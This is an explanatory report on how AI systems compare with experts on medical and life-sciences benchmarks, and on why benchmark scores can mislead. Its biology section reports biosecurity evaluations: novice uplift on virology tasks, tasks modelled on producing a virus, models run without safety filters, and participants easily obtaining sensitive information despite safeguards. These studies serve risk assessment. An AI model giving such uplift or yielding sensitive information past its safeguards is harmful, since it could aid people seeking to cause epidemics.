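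An answer that meets only the second and third criteria scores 10/20, or 50%. An answer that only tells the person to call an ambulance also scores 50%, though it is far more likely to save their life. If the first answer also suggests waiting until morning, its score falls to 10%. The weights reflect some differences in severity, but one vital omission can lower a score by the same amount as two minor ones.

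According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, GPT-4.1's grades agreed with doctors' grades about as well as doctors agreed with one another. In tests from September 2024, doctors could improve the models' answers by editing them, and doctors writing without AI scored lowest. By April 2025, unedited answers from GPT-4.1 and o3 scored higher than the doctors' answers.

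HealthBench scores rose quickly at first, with OpenAI reporting 32.0% for GPT-4o, 59.8% for o3 and 67.2% for GPT-5. But by late 2026 the benchmark had stopped being a useful way to rank models. *InclusionMed* found that the scores of its eight models, from flagships to small ones, had a standard deviation of no more than 4 points. HealthBench didn't meet the project's rule for ordinary saturation, which is three models at 85 or above. One possible reason for the narrow spread is that many of the remaining points depend on criteria that doctors disagree about.

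### HealthBench Professional

In April 2026, OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, a successor to HealthBench that focuses on clinicians' own questions. OpenAI selected its 525 tasks from 15,079 conversations between clinicians and AI. Its physician baseline is much stronger than the one in Microsoft's study. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free AI tool for physicians* reports that OpenAI asked physicians to answer tasks in their own specialty, with unlimited time and web access.

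The physicians scored 43.7%, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1%, and ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of the chatbot for medical work, scored 59.0%. The rubrics give points for completeness, and a doctor writing to a colleague may leave out what the colleague already knows, so the physicians' score doesn't mean that specialists were wrong more than half the time.

GPT-5.4's lead of 4.4 points is also smaller than the effect of one choice about how to run the test. In 22% of the tasks, the clinician asks a follow-up question, so the tester can show the system either the whole conversation or only the last message. *MDIA* (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, 2026) reports that showing its system the whole conversation raised the score by 5 to 6 points. The choice of grader also changed the score of a later version, which got 62.7% with OpenAI's grader and 65.9% with a Google model.

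Newer models score well above the physician baseline. In *InclusionMed*'s November results, GPT-6 Astra scored at least 61% on each of the five kinds of clinical work in HealthBench Professional, so its overall score must be at least 61%, more than 17 points above the physicians'. All ten of the project's highest-ranked models did best at written communication with patients. They did worse at planning and carrying out treatment (median 53.0%) than at assessment and diagnosis (59.1%), so studies of diagnosis alone probably overstate how good AI is at the rest of a doctor's work.

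HealthBench Professional still tests only a single reply. *MoveBench* (2026), a benchmark for sports and health coaching, criticises medical tests in general for treating AI as a source of information and clinical reasoning without testing whether it can provide ongoing, personalised care.

### Simulated consultations

In a real consultation, the doctor must decide what to ask. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Satalkin, 2026) compared a medical AI system called Doctorina with eight physicians in 150 simulated Polish-language primary care consultations. Doctorina's first diagnosis matched the reference diagnosis in 82.0% of cases, compared with 57.0% for the physicians, a difference of 25.0 percentage points (95% CI 17.7 to 32.7).

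The gap halved under a more lenient standard that also accepted the reasonable alternatives listed for each case. Doctorina scored 97.3% and the physicians 85.0%, so many of the physicians' "wrong" answers were on that list. But Doctorina also scored higher for the tests it ordered (89.4 against 66.9) and for initial treatment (83.7 against 61.2), so its advantage wasn't only in which plausible diagnosis it put first.

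Eight physicians are too few to represent a profession, and synthetic patients can't be physically examined. Real people can also be harder to question. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study by Bean, Payne and colleagues published in Nature Medicine in 2026, 1,298 people in Britain read medical scenarios and said what they thought was wrong and where they should seek care. On their own, the AI models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group using their usual methods. The models were from 2024, and newer ones may be better at getting the relevant facts from users, but seven of InclusionMed's ten top models did worse at gathering and clarifying information than on any other type of criterion in HealthBench Professional.

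### Real medical records

Brodeur and colleagues also tested OpenAI's o1 on records from a Boston emergency department. The model and two attending physicians (fully qualified specialists) each gave a second opinion on 79 cases at three stages. Two other attending physicians graded the opinions without knowing who had written them. When asked to guess whether a human or an AI had written an opinion, they answered "can't tell" more than 80% of the time. The table shows how often each opinion included the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

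| Stage | o1 | First physician | Second physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival (triage) | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| Assessment by an emergency physician | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

The model led the better physician by nine patients at triage but only three at admission. The version published in Science in April 2026 covers 76 patients, according to M3 Global Research.

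This is better evidence than a published case because nobody had tidied the records. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public (*In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*, 2026) that the model "works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department". But a nurse or doctor had already chosen what to ask, examined the patient and written down what seemed important, so the study doesn't show that AI could have done the whole assessment. The physicians in the comparison also couldn't examine the patient, so they lacked one of their main advantages. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that emergency doctors often care less about the exact diagnosis than about who needs treatment first and where to send each patient.

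PhysicianBench tests whether AI can both read medical records and act on them. In each of its 100 cases, an agent must find information in a simulated records system, make decisions, place orders and document what it did. An agent completes a case only if it passes every checkpoint. Claude Fable 5.1 did best in *InclusionMed*'s results, completing 62 cases. It passed about 91% of the individual checkpoints, so it probably missed only a few in most of the cases it failed. Across the top ten models, the typical failure rate was highest for carrying out actions, at 17.4%. *InclusionMed* gives no score for physicians on the same cases, so these results don't show whether AI is above or below expert level.

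AI did much worse on healthcare administration. The best models completed 25.3% of the tasks in CHI-Bench, which covers work such as getting an insurer's approval for a treatment.

Missing data is another difficulty. *OCCUBENCH* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on simulated jobs, including emergency triage. Across all the jobs, the average completion rate fell from 67.5% to 53.4% when the simulator left out information without warning. Obvious error messages lowered the rate less, because they prompted the agent to try again. In a hospital, an agent might read a missing allergy entry as "no allergies".

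### Harm and omissions

A missed cold and a missed heart attack lower an accuracy score equally. Brodeur and colleagues therefore also counted "cannot-miss" diagnoses, the dangerous ones a doctor should consider at once. On 18 training cases, o1-preview included a median of 92% of them, which was not significantly better than attending or resident physicians. Its advantage was much clearer in its written reasoning, which graders scored at four stages in each of 20 cases. It got full marks 78 times out of 80, compared with 28 for attending physicians.

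*First, Do NOHARM* (2025) measured harm more directly, using 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor had consulted a specialist. Experts rated how helpful or harmful it would be to take each of 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a scan or starting a drug. The 31 models tested created potential for severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases, depending on the model. Omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary test, accounted for 76.6% of the harmful errors. A reviewer who looked only for false or dangerous statements would therefore miss most of the harm.

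The same study found that the best models were safer than generalist physicians by 9.7 percentage points on its safety measure. It also found that scores on existing AI and medical tests were only moderately correlated with safety, so a hospital can't assume that the model with the highest test scores is the safest.

An AI could avoid most omissions by recommending every test it can think of, but unnecessary tests waste money and expose patients to false alarms and sometimes to risky follow-up procedures. A fair measure of harm should therefore count both missed and unnecessary care. Xi (2026), in *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs*, reports that, across 200 cases, the tests and referrals that models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as the physicians' choices. Good instructions may help, since Microsoft reported that MAI-DxO, which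 takes cost into account, spent 20% less than physicians and 70% less than its underlying model did alone.

### Studies with actual patients

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, published by Penda Health and OpenAI in July 2025, is the best-known field study of an AI model in everyday care. It compared clinicians who had a tool called AI Consult with clinicians who didn't, across 39,849 visits at 15 of Penda's primary care clinics in Nairobi. The tool used an OpenAI model to check the clinician's notes and decisions during the visit, and it interrupted only when it found a possible problem. The clinician made every final decision.

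Independent physicians then reviewed a sample of the visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Penda and OpenAI estimated that using it in all of Penda's clinics would prevent diagnostic errors in about 22,000 visits a year. But when staff later asked patients how they were, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Many patients in primary care recover whatever the doctor does, so a study needs a very large number of patients to detect an effect on health.

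The study compared Penda clinicians using the AI with Penda clinicians working as usual, not with specialists. It measured how much the AI helped clinicians, so it doesn't show that the AI could have treated the patients alone. OpenAI also had an interest in the result. Still, the study provides stronger evidence than a simulation would that AI can reduce errors in real care. Clinicians used the tool more after Penda encouraged them to, so a clinic that installed it without encouraging its use might see less benefit.

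*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, Nature Medicine, 2026) reports a randomised trial of more than 2,000 patients in China. Before seeing a specialist, some patients used a chatbot that took their history and sent the specialist a summary. Their consultations were about 29% shorter, and both patients and specialists gave better ratings. This is good evidence that AI can do one part of a consultation, but shorter visits and better ratings don't show that patients became healthier.

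Other results from 2026 suggest that AI helps doctors less than its own scores imply. Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026) describes a meta-analysis in which language models slightly raised doctors' diagnostic accuracy. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) covers a clinical trial of certified diagnostic software that saved doctors time without making their diagnoses more accurate. On Brodeur and colleagues' six diagnostic cases, GPT-4 alone scored 92%, doctors using it 76% and doctors with ordinary references 74%. The doctors must often have overlooked or rejected good advice, or not asked for it.

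AI may help more when it drafts a document than when it advises on a decision. In a London trial, AI drafted discharge summaries, which tell a patient's next doctor what happened in hospital. Yesil (2026), in *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial*, reports that the drafts reduced later safety risks and that clinicians approved them. The trial compared the drafts with summaries by rushed doctors, who often leave things out. That is a low standard for "expert", but the right one for a hospital deciding whether to use the system.

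### Is it enough to be better on average?

A September 2026 paper in JAMA, the journal of the American Medical Association, reviewed hundreds of studies and argued that AI was starting to surpass doctors in many respects. Its prediction that AI might soon care for patients independently, and do it better, drew objections from the profession, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家.

One reason for caution is that a better average can hide more of the worst errors. Suppose an AI makes errors with 5% of patients and doctors make them with 10%. But one in ten of the AI's errors is severe, compared with one in fifty of the doctors'. If a severe error does as much harm as 100 minor ones, the totals for 1,000 patients are:

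| | Minor errors | Severe errors | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 45 | 5 | 45 + 5 × 100 = 545 |
| Doctors | 98 | 2 | 98 + 2 × 100 = 298 |

The AI makes half as many errors but does almost twice as much harm. Its errors may also be more alike than those of different doctors. A flaw in a widely used model could affect patients in thousands of clinics before anyone noticed, whereas one doctor's blind spot affects only that doctor's patients. However, once the flaw was found, the developer could correct it everywhere at once.

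Defenders of medical AI rightly reply that doctors also make severe errors, and that it is unfair to compare an AI's worst mistakes with an ideal doctor who makes none. A health system that rejected an AI for making two severe errors per 1,000 patients, when its doctors made five, would harm its patients. NOHARM gives some reason to think that the best models already do better than generalists on safety. These points support measuring severe errors in the same way for AI and doctors, but they don't justify relying on average accuracy.

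Few studies are large enough to do that. If the true rates of severe error were 0.5% and 0.2%, as in the example, a trial would need about 6,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At those rates, fewer than one severe error would be expected among the Boston study's 79 patients, whether the AI or the doctors treated them, so even a perfect record would have been almost no evidence about severe errors. A trial on the scale of Penda's could settle the question if independent physicians reviewed enough of the visits and graded each error by severity without knowing whether a doctor or an AI had made it.

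## What counts as expert level in the life sciences?

A biologist has to work out why an experiment failed, decide what to try next and then carry it out by hand. Testers can assess the knowledge and decisions on a computer, but testing the hands-on work requires a laboratory and people willing to spend weeks there. AI systems' results are much better in computer-based tests than in laboratory tests.

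### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers laboratory methods and how to troubleshoot failed experiments. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), virology experts developed and reviewed its 279 questions, which leave out explicitly hazardous material. Of these questions, 172 require interpreting an image.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that each question lists 4 to 10 statements, and the test-taker has to identify all the true ones. For the human baseline, expert virologists answered unseen questions in their own specialities. They had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except AI and colleagues.

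The experts scored 21.1% on the 107 questions without images, partly because an answer earns credit only if it judges every statement in the question correctly. Someone who judges each statement correctly 77% of the time, independently of the others, would get a six-statement question completely right about 21% of the time (0.77⁶). To double that score, a model would have to judge about 87% of the statements correctly. A large lead on the VCT can therefore come from a modest advantage in knowledge.

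In the test's 2025 results, the leading reasoning model outperformed 94% of the virologists, even within their own areas. Matching questions to specialities makes this comparison fairer than most, because an expert on one family of viruses doesn't lose points for not knowing about another. If these virologists were typical of the profession, the model was above the 90th percentile that the Forecasting Research Institute uses in its definition of AGI, though only for one kind of task. Each question also describes the failed experiment, whereas in a laboratory someone has to notice which details matter.

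AI reached this level years earlier than most experts had expected. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 study by the institute, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about several possible AI capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most of the experts expected these capabilities between 2030 and 2040, according to the institute's post *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. But OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, could already match a group of top virologists.

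This mistake matters because the experts' estimates of danger depended on what AI could do. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI had several of the capabilities. An expert who thought those capabilities were a decade away would have used the lower figure until then. We can't just switch to 1.5%, though, because o3's result on one test doesn't show that AI has the other capabilities.

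### Designing and analysing research

Research tasks take longer than exam questions, so human baselines for them are more expensive. Zhang and colleagues used two sets of tasks that resemble research. One was the Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark (ABC-Bench), whose baseline comes from biologists given up to five hours per task. The other, Long-Form Virology, poses an expert-level design problem.

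Scores on such tasks depend on how testers treat refusals. On Long-Form Virology, Zhang and colleagues averaged ten attempts by each of four models and scored refusals as zero, whereas OpenAI counts refusals as correct in its biology tests for the High threshold. Scoring refusals as zero gives a result closer to what an ordinary user can get from the model, while OpenAI's rule allows for abilities that refusals may hide.

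Protein design is a more objective test, because a laboratory can make the protein and measure whether it works. Anthropic asked its models Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8 to design proteins that attach to chosen targets, a common first step towards a drug. Adaptyv, a laboratory company, tested the designs and concluded that the models showed expert-level skill and matched or exceeded human experts on many of the tasks.

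Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes how the company tried to stop the models from copying known answers. Anthropic included two new targets from Adaptyv's recent competitions and required Claude to check that its designs were original. In one version of the test, each model worked on all the targets at once for 48 hours, with up to 12,500 hours on powerful Nvidia chips to run specialised design programs.

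At an assumed price of $2.50 per hour of chip time, the full allowance costs about $31,000. Under the Forecasting Research Institute's cost rule, that cost would be acceptable if the same work took a $100-an-hour designer at least 62 hours. The specialised programs also contributed to the result, though human designers use such programs too.

This is better evidence of expertise than a quiz because whether a protein binds to its target doesn't depend on a judge's taste. But Adaptyv ran the project with Anthropic and sells this kind of testing, so both companies benefit from a good result. Anthropic also chose the targets, so the project didn't test whether the AI could choose a worthwhile problem, which is a large part of a senior scientist's job.

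### Anthropic's enzyme discovery

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had made a discovery in biology "with only high-level direction from our scientists" (*Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, 2026). CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that became a widely used gene-editing tool. Researchers first noticed it as an odd repeating pattern in DNA.

*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic's scientists gave Claude a single brief to find new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. One agent planned and ran each task, another reviewed it, and agents opened new tasks as they went. In 21.5 hours, about 950 agents worked through a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters and filed 19 reports for people to review.

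The discovery came from a side investigation. An agent was reading the DNA beside an unusual enzyme when it noticed a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the copies, checked the pattern against known systems and published research, and reported it. In the laboratory, Anthropic's scientists confirmed that the repeats produce a set of short RNAs. They had not shown that the enzyme is active, and the system's function was still unknown in early October.

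Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The team hadn't published its findings but had discussed them with Claude. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that he said Anthropic's finding matched their work. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication, that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team couldn't see them. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) found no evidence in the published reports to settle the matter.

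Mestre's account makes the finding less original, but not necessarily less impressive. If Anthropic is right about the training data, the agents independently spotted something that specialists had considered worth years of study. If the team's unpublished work did reach the model, the agents may have partly recalled the answer. Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* reports that Mestre himself thinks the real question is whether the AI got there by its own reasoning or with help from his team's work.

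Mestre's team was studying the enzymes, while Claude's search only had to find them, so the result doesn't show that AI did four years of work in a day. A fair comparison would require giving human specialists the same database and brief, then counting the useful leads they found and the hours they spent.

Other biologists objected to the word "discovery". A widely shared post, endorsed by the head of the drugmaker Eli Lilly, argued that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what they do (MIT Technology Review, summarised in *Media Monitor*, 2026). Anthropic's own example of CRISPR supports both sides, because someone had to notice the odd repeats, but they became valuable only after other researchers learned what they were for.

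The work was also less independent than the announcement suggests. According to Anthropic's technical report, quoted in Bot Mutiny, the search ran "without human intervention", but afterwards "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". People also chose the problem, reviewed the 19 reports and did all the laboratory work.

The case is therefore good evidence that AI can screen a huge database without help and find leads that interest experts. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, called this lead "genuinely intriguing". The case is weak evidence that AI can carry out a whole research project alone. We also can't estimate a success rate from a single success. We would need to know how many of the other 18 reports held up and how many similar searches found nothing.

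### Does AI help novices?

Two studies from 2026 measured the uplift that novices get from AI by comparing novices given AI models from around mid-2025 with novices who had only the internet. Zhang and colleagues gave their participants problems to solve on a computer. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues had theirs work in a real laboratory (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026).

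| | On a computer | In a laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Study | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
| Participants | 57 novices | 153 novices, mostly undergraduates |
| Tasks | Eight sets of written, coding and design problems | Five practical tasks, such as growing cells |
| Time | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks |
| Estimated uplift | 4.16 times as accurate | 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task |
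| 95% interval | 2.63 to 6.87 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The computer study found a large benefit. Novices with AI outperformed the experts on three of the four tests with an expert baseline. Some of that lead may be due to time, since the study was designed to give novices plenty of time, while the experts had at most half an hour per question. Only ten people took the written tests, but each did some questions with AI and others without it, which controls for differences in ability.

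The models alone often did better than the novices who used them. Like the doctors who used GPT-4, the novices didn't get the full benefit of the AI. Despite the safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty obtaining sensitive information.

The laboratory trial, which the nonprofit Active Site ran in summer 2025, was much harder. Its tasks modelled the general process of producing a virus in a laboratory. Participants received safety training but no written procedures and no instruction in using the equipment. They had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

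The main measure was whether a participant completed all three central tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people did (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). With so few successes, the results are consistent with AI reducing the success rate by three-quarters or raising it 2.6-fold, so they don't show that AI made people worse. Even if AI had doubled the rate, a trial of this size would probably not have detected it.

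Other measures were more favourable to the AI group. In that group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner, and for almost every intermediate step of the later tasks, more people reached it in the AI group than in the internet group.

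The estimate of 1.42 combines all five tasks. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Under this analysis, there is an 86% probability that AI helps with a typical task of this kind. AI most likely gave novices a modest advantage, mainly in getting started. An improvement as large as the fourfold one on the computer looks very unlikely for the models of that time.

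In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict the trial's results. Most expected AI to be more useful than it was. They also overestimated the novices without AI, predicting that 12% would finish the central tasks when about 7% did. Specialists had underestimated AI on troubleshooting questions but overestimated its value in the laboratory, so a forecast about one is a poor guide to the other.

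### Why a high test score need not mean laboratory success

An experiment requires many steps to go right, so help with one may make little difference to the outcome. In the internet group, 42 people succeeded at growing cells, but only five completed all three central tasks. If AI had enabled everyone in that group to grow cells and the other steps had stayed as difficult, about 12% (5/42) would have completed all three tasks.

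AI can also be wrong about details that a novice can't check. In the DNA assembly task, the models often recommended incorrect sequences and materials. The AI group placed its first orders sooner but was about as likely as the internet group to order the right things. An experienced biologist might have caught the errors before ordering.

Other obstacles are physical. Much of a biologist's skill is tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words, such as how to handle cells without contaminating them. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, presumably because it let them watch someone do the work. Among AI users, those who used AI more or uploaded more photographs were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells.

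A counterargument is that people can write down some tacit knowledge and teach it to AI. In a post on scientific research, Anthropic reports that a team working on rare diseases found that Claude approached diagnosis differently from a clinician. The team interviewed an expert, documented the process step by step and taught it to Claude, which then performed well. This is a developer's account of its own product, but the method is plausible. The VCT also consists of practical knowledge that experts were able to write down as questions.

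Written advice works best for reasoning, because an expert can explain which possibility to rule out first more easily than how firmly to press a pipette. Better models may therefore correct errors in DNA sequences sooner than they improve a novice's manual technique. Videos can convey some manual skills that text can't, but a novice still needs practice.

Automation could make manual laboratory skills less important. Adaptyv's customers, including AI agents, can send protein designs over the internet to a laboratory where machines test them. Customers need no manual skill for standard tests like these, so AI's ability to design experiments matters much more. Experiments that no automated laboratory offers would still need someone who can do them by hand.

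## How far can the scores be trusted?

AI helped novices far more with biology problems on a computer than with experiments in a laboratory. Similarly, a system's score on any benchmark can differ from how well it would do the actual job. Six conditions must hold for a score to support the claim that a system can do the job, and most of them can fail in ways that make the score either overstate or understate the system's ability.

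| Condition | The score is too high if | The score is too low if |
|---|---|---|
| The system succeeds every time | Testers count one success in several attempts | Testers demand consistency in work where retries are cheap |
| The graders are right | They pass work that only looks finished | They fail good work over one misread criterion |
| The tasks represent the job | They leave out clients, colleagues and missing information | The builders kept only tasks that models had failed |
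| The human baseline is fair | The people lacked time, tools or context | The baseline is the best of several experts |
| The model hasn't seen the answers | It trained on them | (Seeing the answers can only help) |
| The tested set-up matches the one in use | Testers spent more than a customer would | The model had poor tools, or a safety filter blocked it |

Whether it is worse for a score to be too high or too low depends on the decision. A bank that plans to stop checking an AI's payments should worry about overestimates, while a developer deciding whether a model needs safeguards should worry more about underestimates.

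### Reliability

If a system is right 90% of the time and its attempts are independent, it will be right on all of eight attempts 43% of the time (0.9⁸). To be right on all eight 90% of the time, it would need a success rate of 98.7% per attempt.

Some tasks are harder than others, so an average of 90% can describe very different systems. One system might have a 90% chance on every task. Another might always succeed on nine tasks out of ten and always fail on the tenth. If both try every task eight times, the first should succeed all eight times on 43% of tasks and the second on 90%. For a given average, uneven difficulty can only raise this share, so these are the two extremes. The second system is much more useful to an employer who can find out which tasks it fails.

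*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) had four models attempt each of 50 simulated banking tasks eight times. On the 25 single-request tasks, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 had similar success rates, 38.5% and 42.0%. But Opus passed six of those tasks on all eight attempts, while Gemini failed every task at least once. A bank might consider giving Opus those six kinds of work, although eight successes in a row are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 31%.

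Repeating a task doesn't help if the system makes the same mistake each time. In one of Rupawalla's tasks, the bank had to credit a customer for returned payments and charge the processing fees. All four models subtracted the fees from the credit and then charged them again, in 27 of 32 attempts overall. A bank that used one of these models to check another would probably have missed the mistake.

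In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested consistency on much easier questions. They wrote 136 groups of four closely related questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The same five averaged 86% when credit for a group required answering all four questions correctly four times each.

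The table compares the two ways of counting repeated attempts. The last column shows the chance that a model would succeed on every attempt if all tasks were equally hard for it and its attempts were independent.

| Test and model | Attempts | Average success rate | At least one success | Success every time | Every time, if all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's First Exam, GPT-6.2 Astra | 16 | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% | 70% |
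| Humanity's First Exam, Claude Opus 5.5 | 16 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% | 23% |
| Bank-World, Claude Opus 5.5 | 8 | 42.0% | 68% | 24% | 0.1% |
| Bank-World, Gemini 4 Argon | 8 | 38.5% | 76% | 0% | 0.05% |

The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on one try and 97.5% when it had to answer the same question correctly four times. Most of its inconsistency appeared only when the question changed slightly. Across the 12 best models, failing one version of a question only weakly predicted failing the others. A company that tests an AI ten times on the same invoice may therefore learn little about how it will handle other invoices.

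These results probably exaggerate how often models fail at simple everyday requests, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model got wrong. Misreading pictures accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which matters more to an architect than to a lawyer working with text.

Counting a task as passed if at least one attempt succeeds is the wrong measure for most jobs. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) notes that, on a test that never changes, a program could match this score by storing one successful run and replaying it blindly. The measure makes sense when someone can easily recognise the successful attempt, as a hacker can when an attack works. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) treats it as an optimistic bound on ability, and success on every attempt as a pessimistic bound.

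Consistency is only part of reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) also measures whether an agent copes with reworded requests and broken tools, whether its confidence matches its results, and how much harm its failures do. Across 15 models, the paper found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. It dates from February, and newer models may be more reliable.

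An agent that flags the tasks it is likely to have failed can be useful even if it fails fairly often. Suppose an agent does 100 tasks and gets 10 wrong, but flags 15 as doubtful, including nine of the 10 failures. A person who checks only those 15 leaves one error among the other 85 tasks. Without the flags, that person would have to check 90 tasks to catch nine errors on average.

The severity of failures needs a separate measure. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1% would still have an excellent average.

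### More attempts or more tasks?

Running each task several times gives a better estimate of how a system does on those tasks. It says less about the job, which includes tasks that aren't in the test. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two sources of error. If a test has *M* tasks with *N* attempts at each, the variance of the average score is:

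variance = [*τ*² + average of *ρ*(1 − *ρ*)/*N*] / *M*

Here *ρ* is the system's true success rate on a task, and *τ*² is the variance of *ρ* across tasks. Extra attempts shrink only the second term.

Suppose a system succeeds 90% of the time on half of a job's tasks and 10% of the time on the rest. With 25 tasks and one attempt at each, the standard error of its score is 10 percentage points. Eight attempts at each task reduce it to 8.3 points, and no number of attempts can bring it below 8. A single attempt at each of 50 tasks reduces it to 7.1. Adding tasks is therefore better than repeating them if the goal is to estimate how often the system succeeds across the whole job.

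The formula assumes that the tasks are independent draws from the job. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* warns that tasks in the same application share many steps, so a system tends to pass or fail them together, which makes the usual margins of error far too narrow. Milletarì and Kundu note that extra attempts cannot correct a test with the wrong mix of tasks.

### Who grades the work?

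Human graders are expensive, so many benchmarks use an AI model as the judge. The Center for AI Safety tried this on the Remote Labor Index, in which people decide whether a client would accept an AI's freelance work. The AI judge was an agent that opened the AI's files and the human freelancer's, then decided the same question. The Center tuned the judge so that its pass rate on four older models matched the human graders' 3.3%, then ran it on two newer models.

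| Model | Human graders | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge overstated GPT-5.5's automation rate nearly threefold, but it could have done so while agreeing with the human graders on 88% of projects. The human graders failed GPT-5.5 on 93.75% of the projects, so wrongly passing about one in eight of those failures would add 12 points to its score.

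Judging a deliverable can be as hard as making it. A judge has to open GPT-5.5's 3D model in the right program and inspect its geometry to notice that the bathroom picture didn't come from it, and current agents are bad at operating such programs. Better-looking failures probably also fool judges more often, which would explain why settings that worked for older AI models failed for newer ones.

The judge still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so the Center considers it useful for tracking relative progress. Studies in other professions found similar problems:

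- **Law:** In *BenGER* (2026), a test of German legal reasoning, one AI judge was good enough to replace an expert when grading answers written by people, but not when grading answers written by AI.
- **Patents:** *Vibe Patenting* (2026) compared an AI judge with a patent attorney. Their scores were fairly well correlated overall (0.72), but the judge gave systematically higher marks for drawings and disclosure.
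- **Management:** In *EuroExec* (2026), a test of executive decisions, an AI judge overestimated the best models and underestimated the worst. This exaggerated the differences between models and produced a misleadingly strong correlation with human scores.

AI judges can also be too strict. In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) had people recheck some of their AI judge's verdicts on everyday tasks for personal assistants. These reviewers overturned 16 of the 80 "fail" verdicts and 12 of the 198 "pass" verdicts. A task passes only if it meets every criterion, so one wrong "fail" is enough to reject good work.

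A report that a judge agrees with humans also means little unless it specifies which humans. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with those of three experts and five crowdworkers. The correlations were 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers, even though the crowdworkers' combined ratings were also reliable. For professional work, the relevant comparison is with people who know the profession.

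The best remedy is to have experts grade a sample of every new model's work and to correct the judge's scores accordingly. Programs can also check some results. Rupawalla's tests, for example, check which payments the AI made, so they catch a missing payment even if the AI's status report is convincing. But such checks suit work with a definite result, and a benchmark that used only them would leave out much of what professionals do.

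### What the tasks leave out

In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Epoch AI, February 2026), Brand and Burnham reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents. They expected progress on all three to go along with real usefulness, but concluded that the tasks were too self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could automate whole professions.

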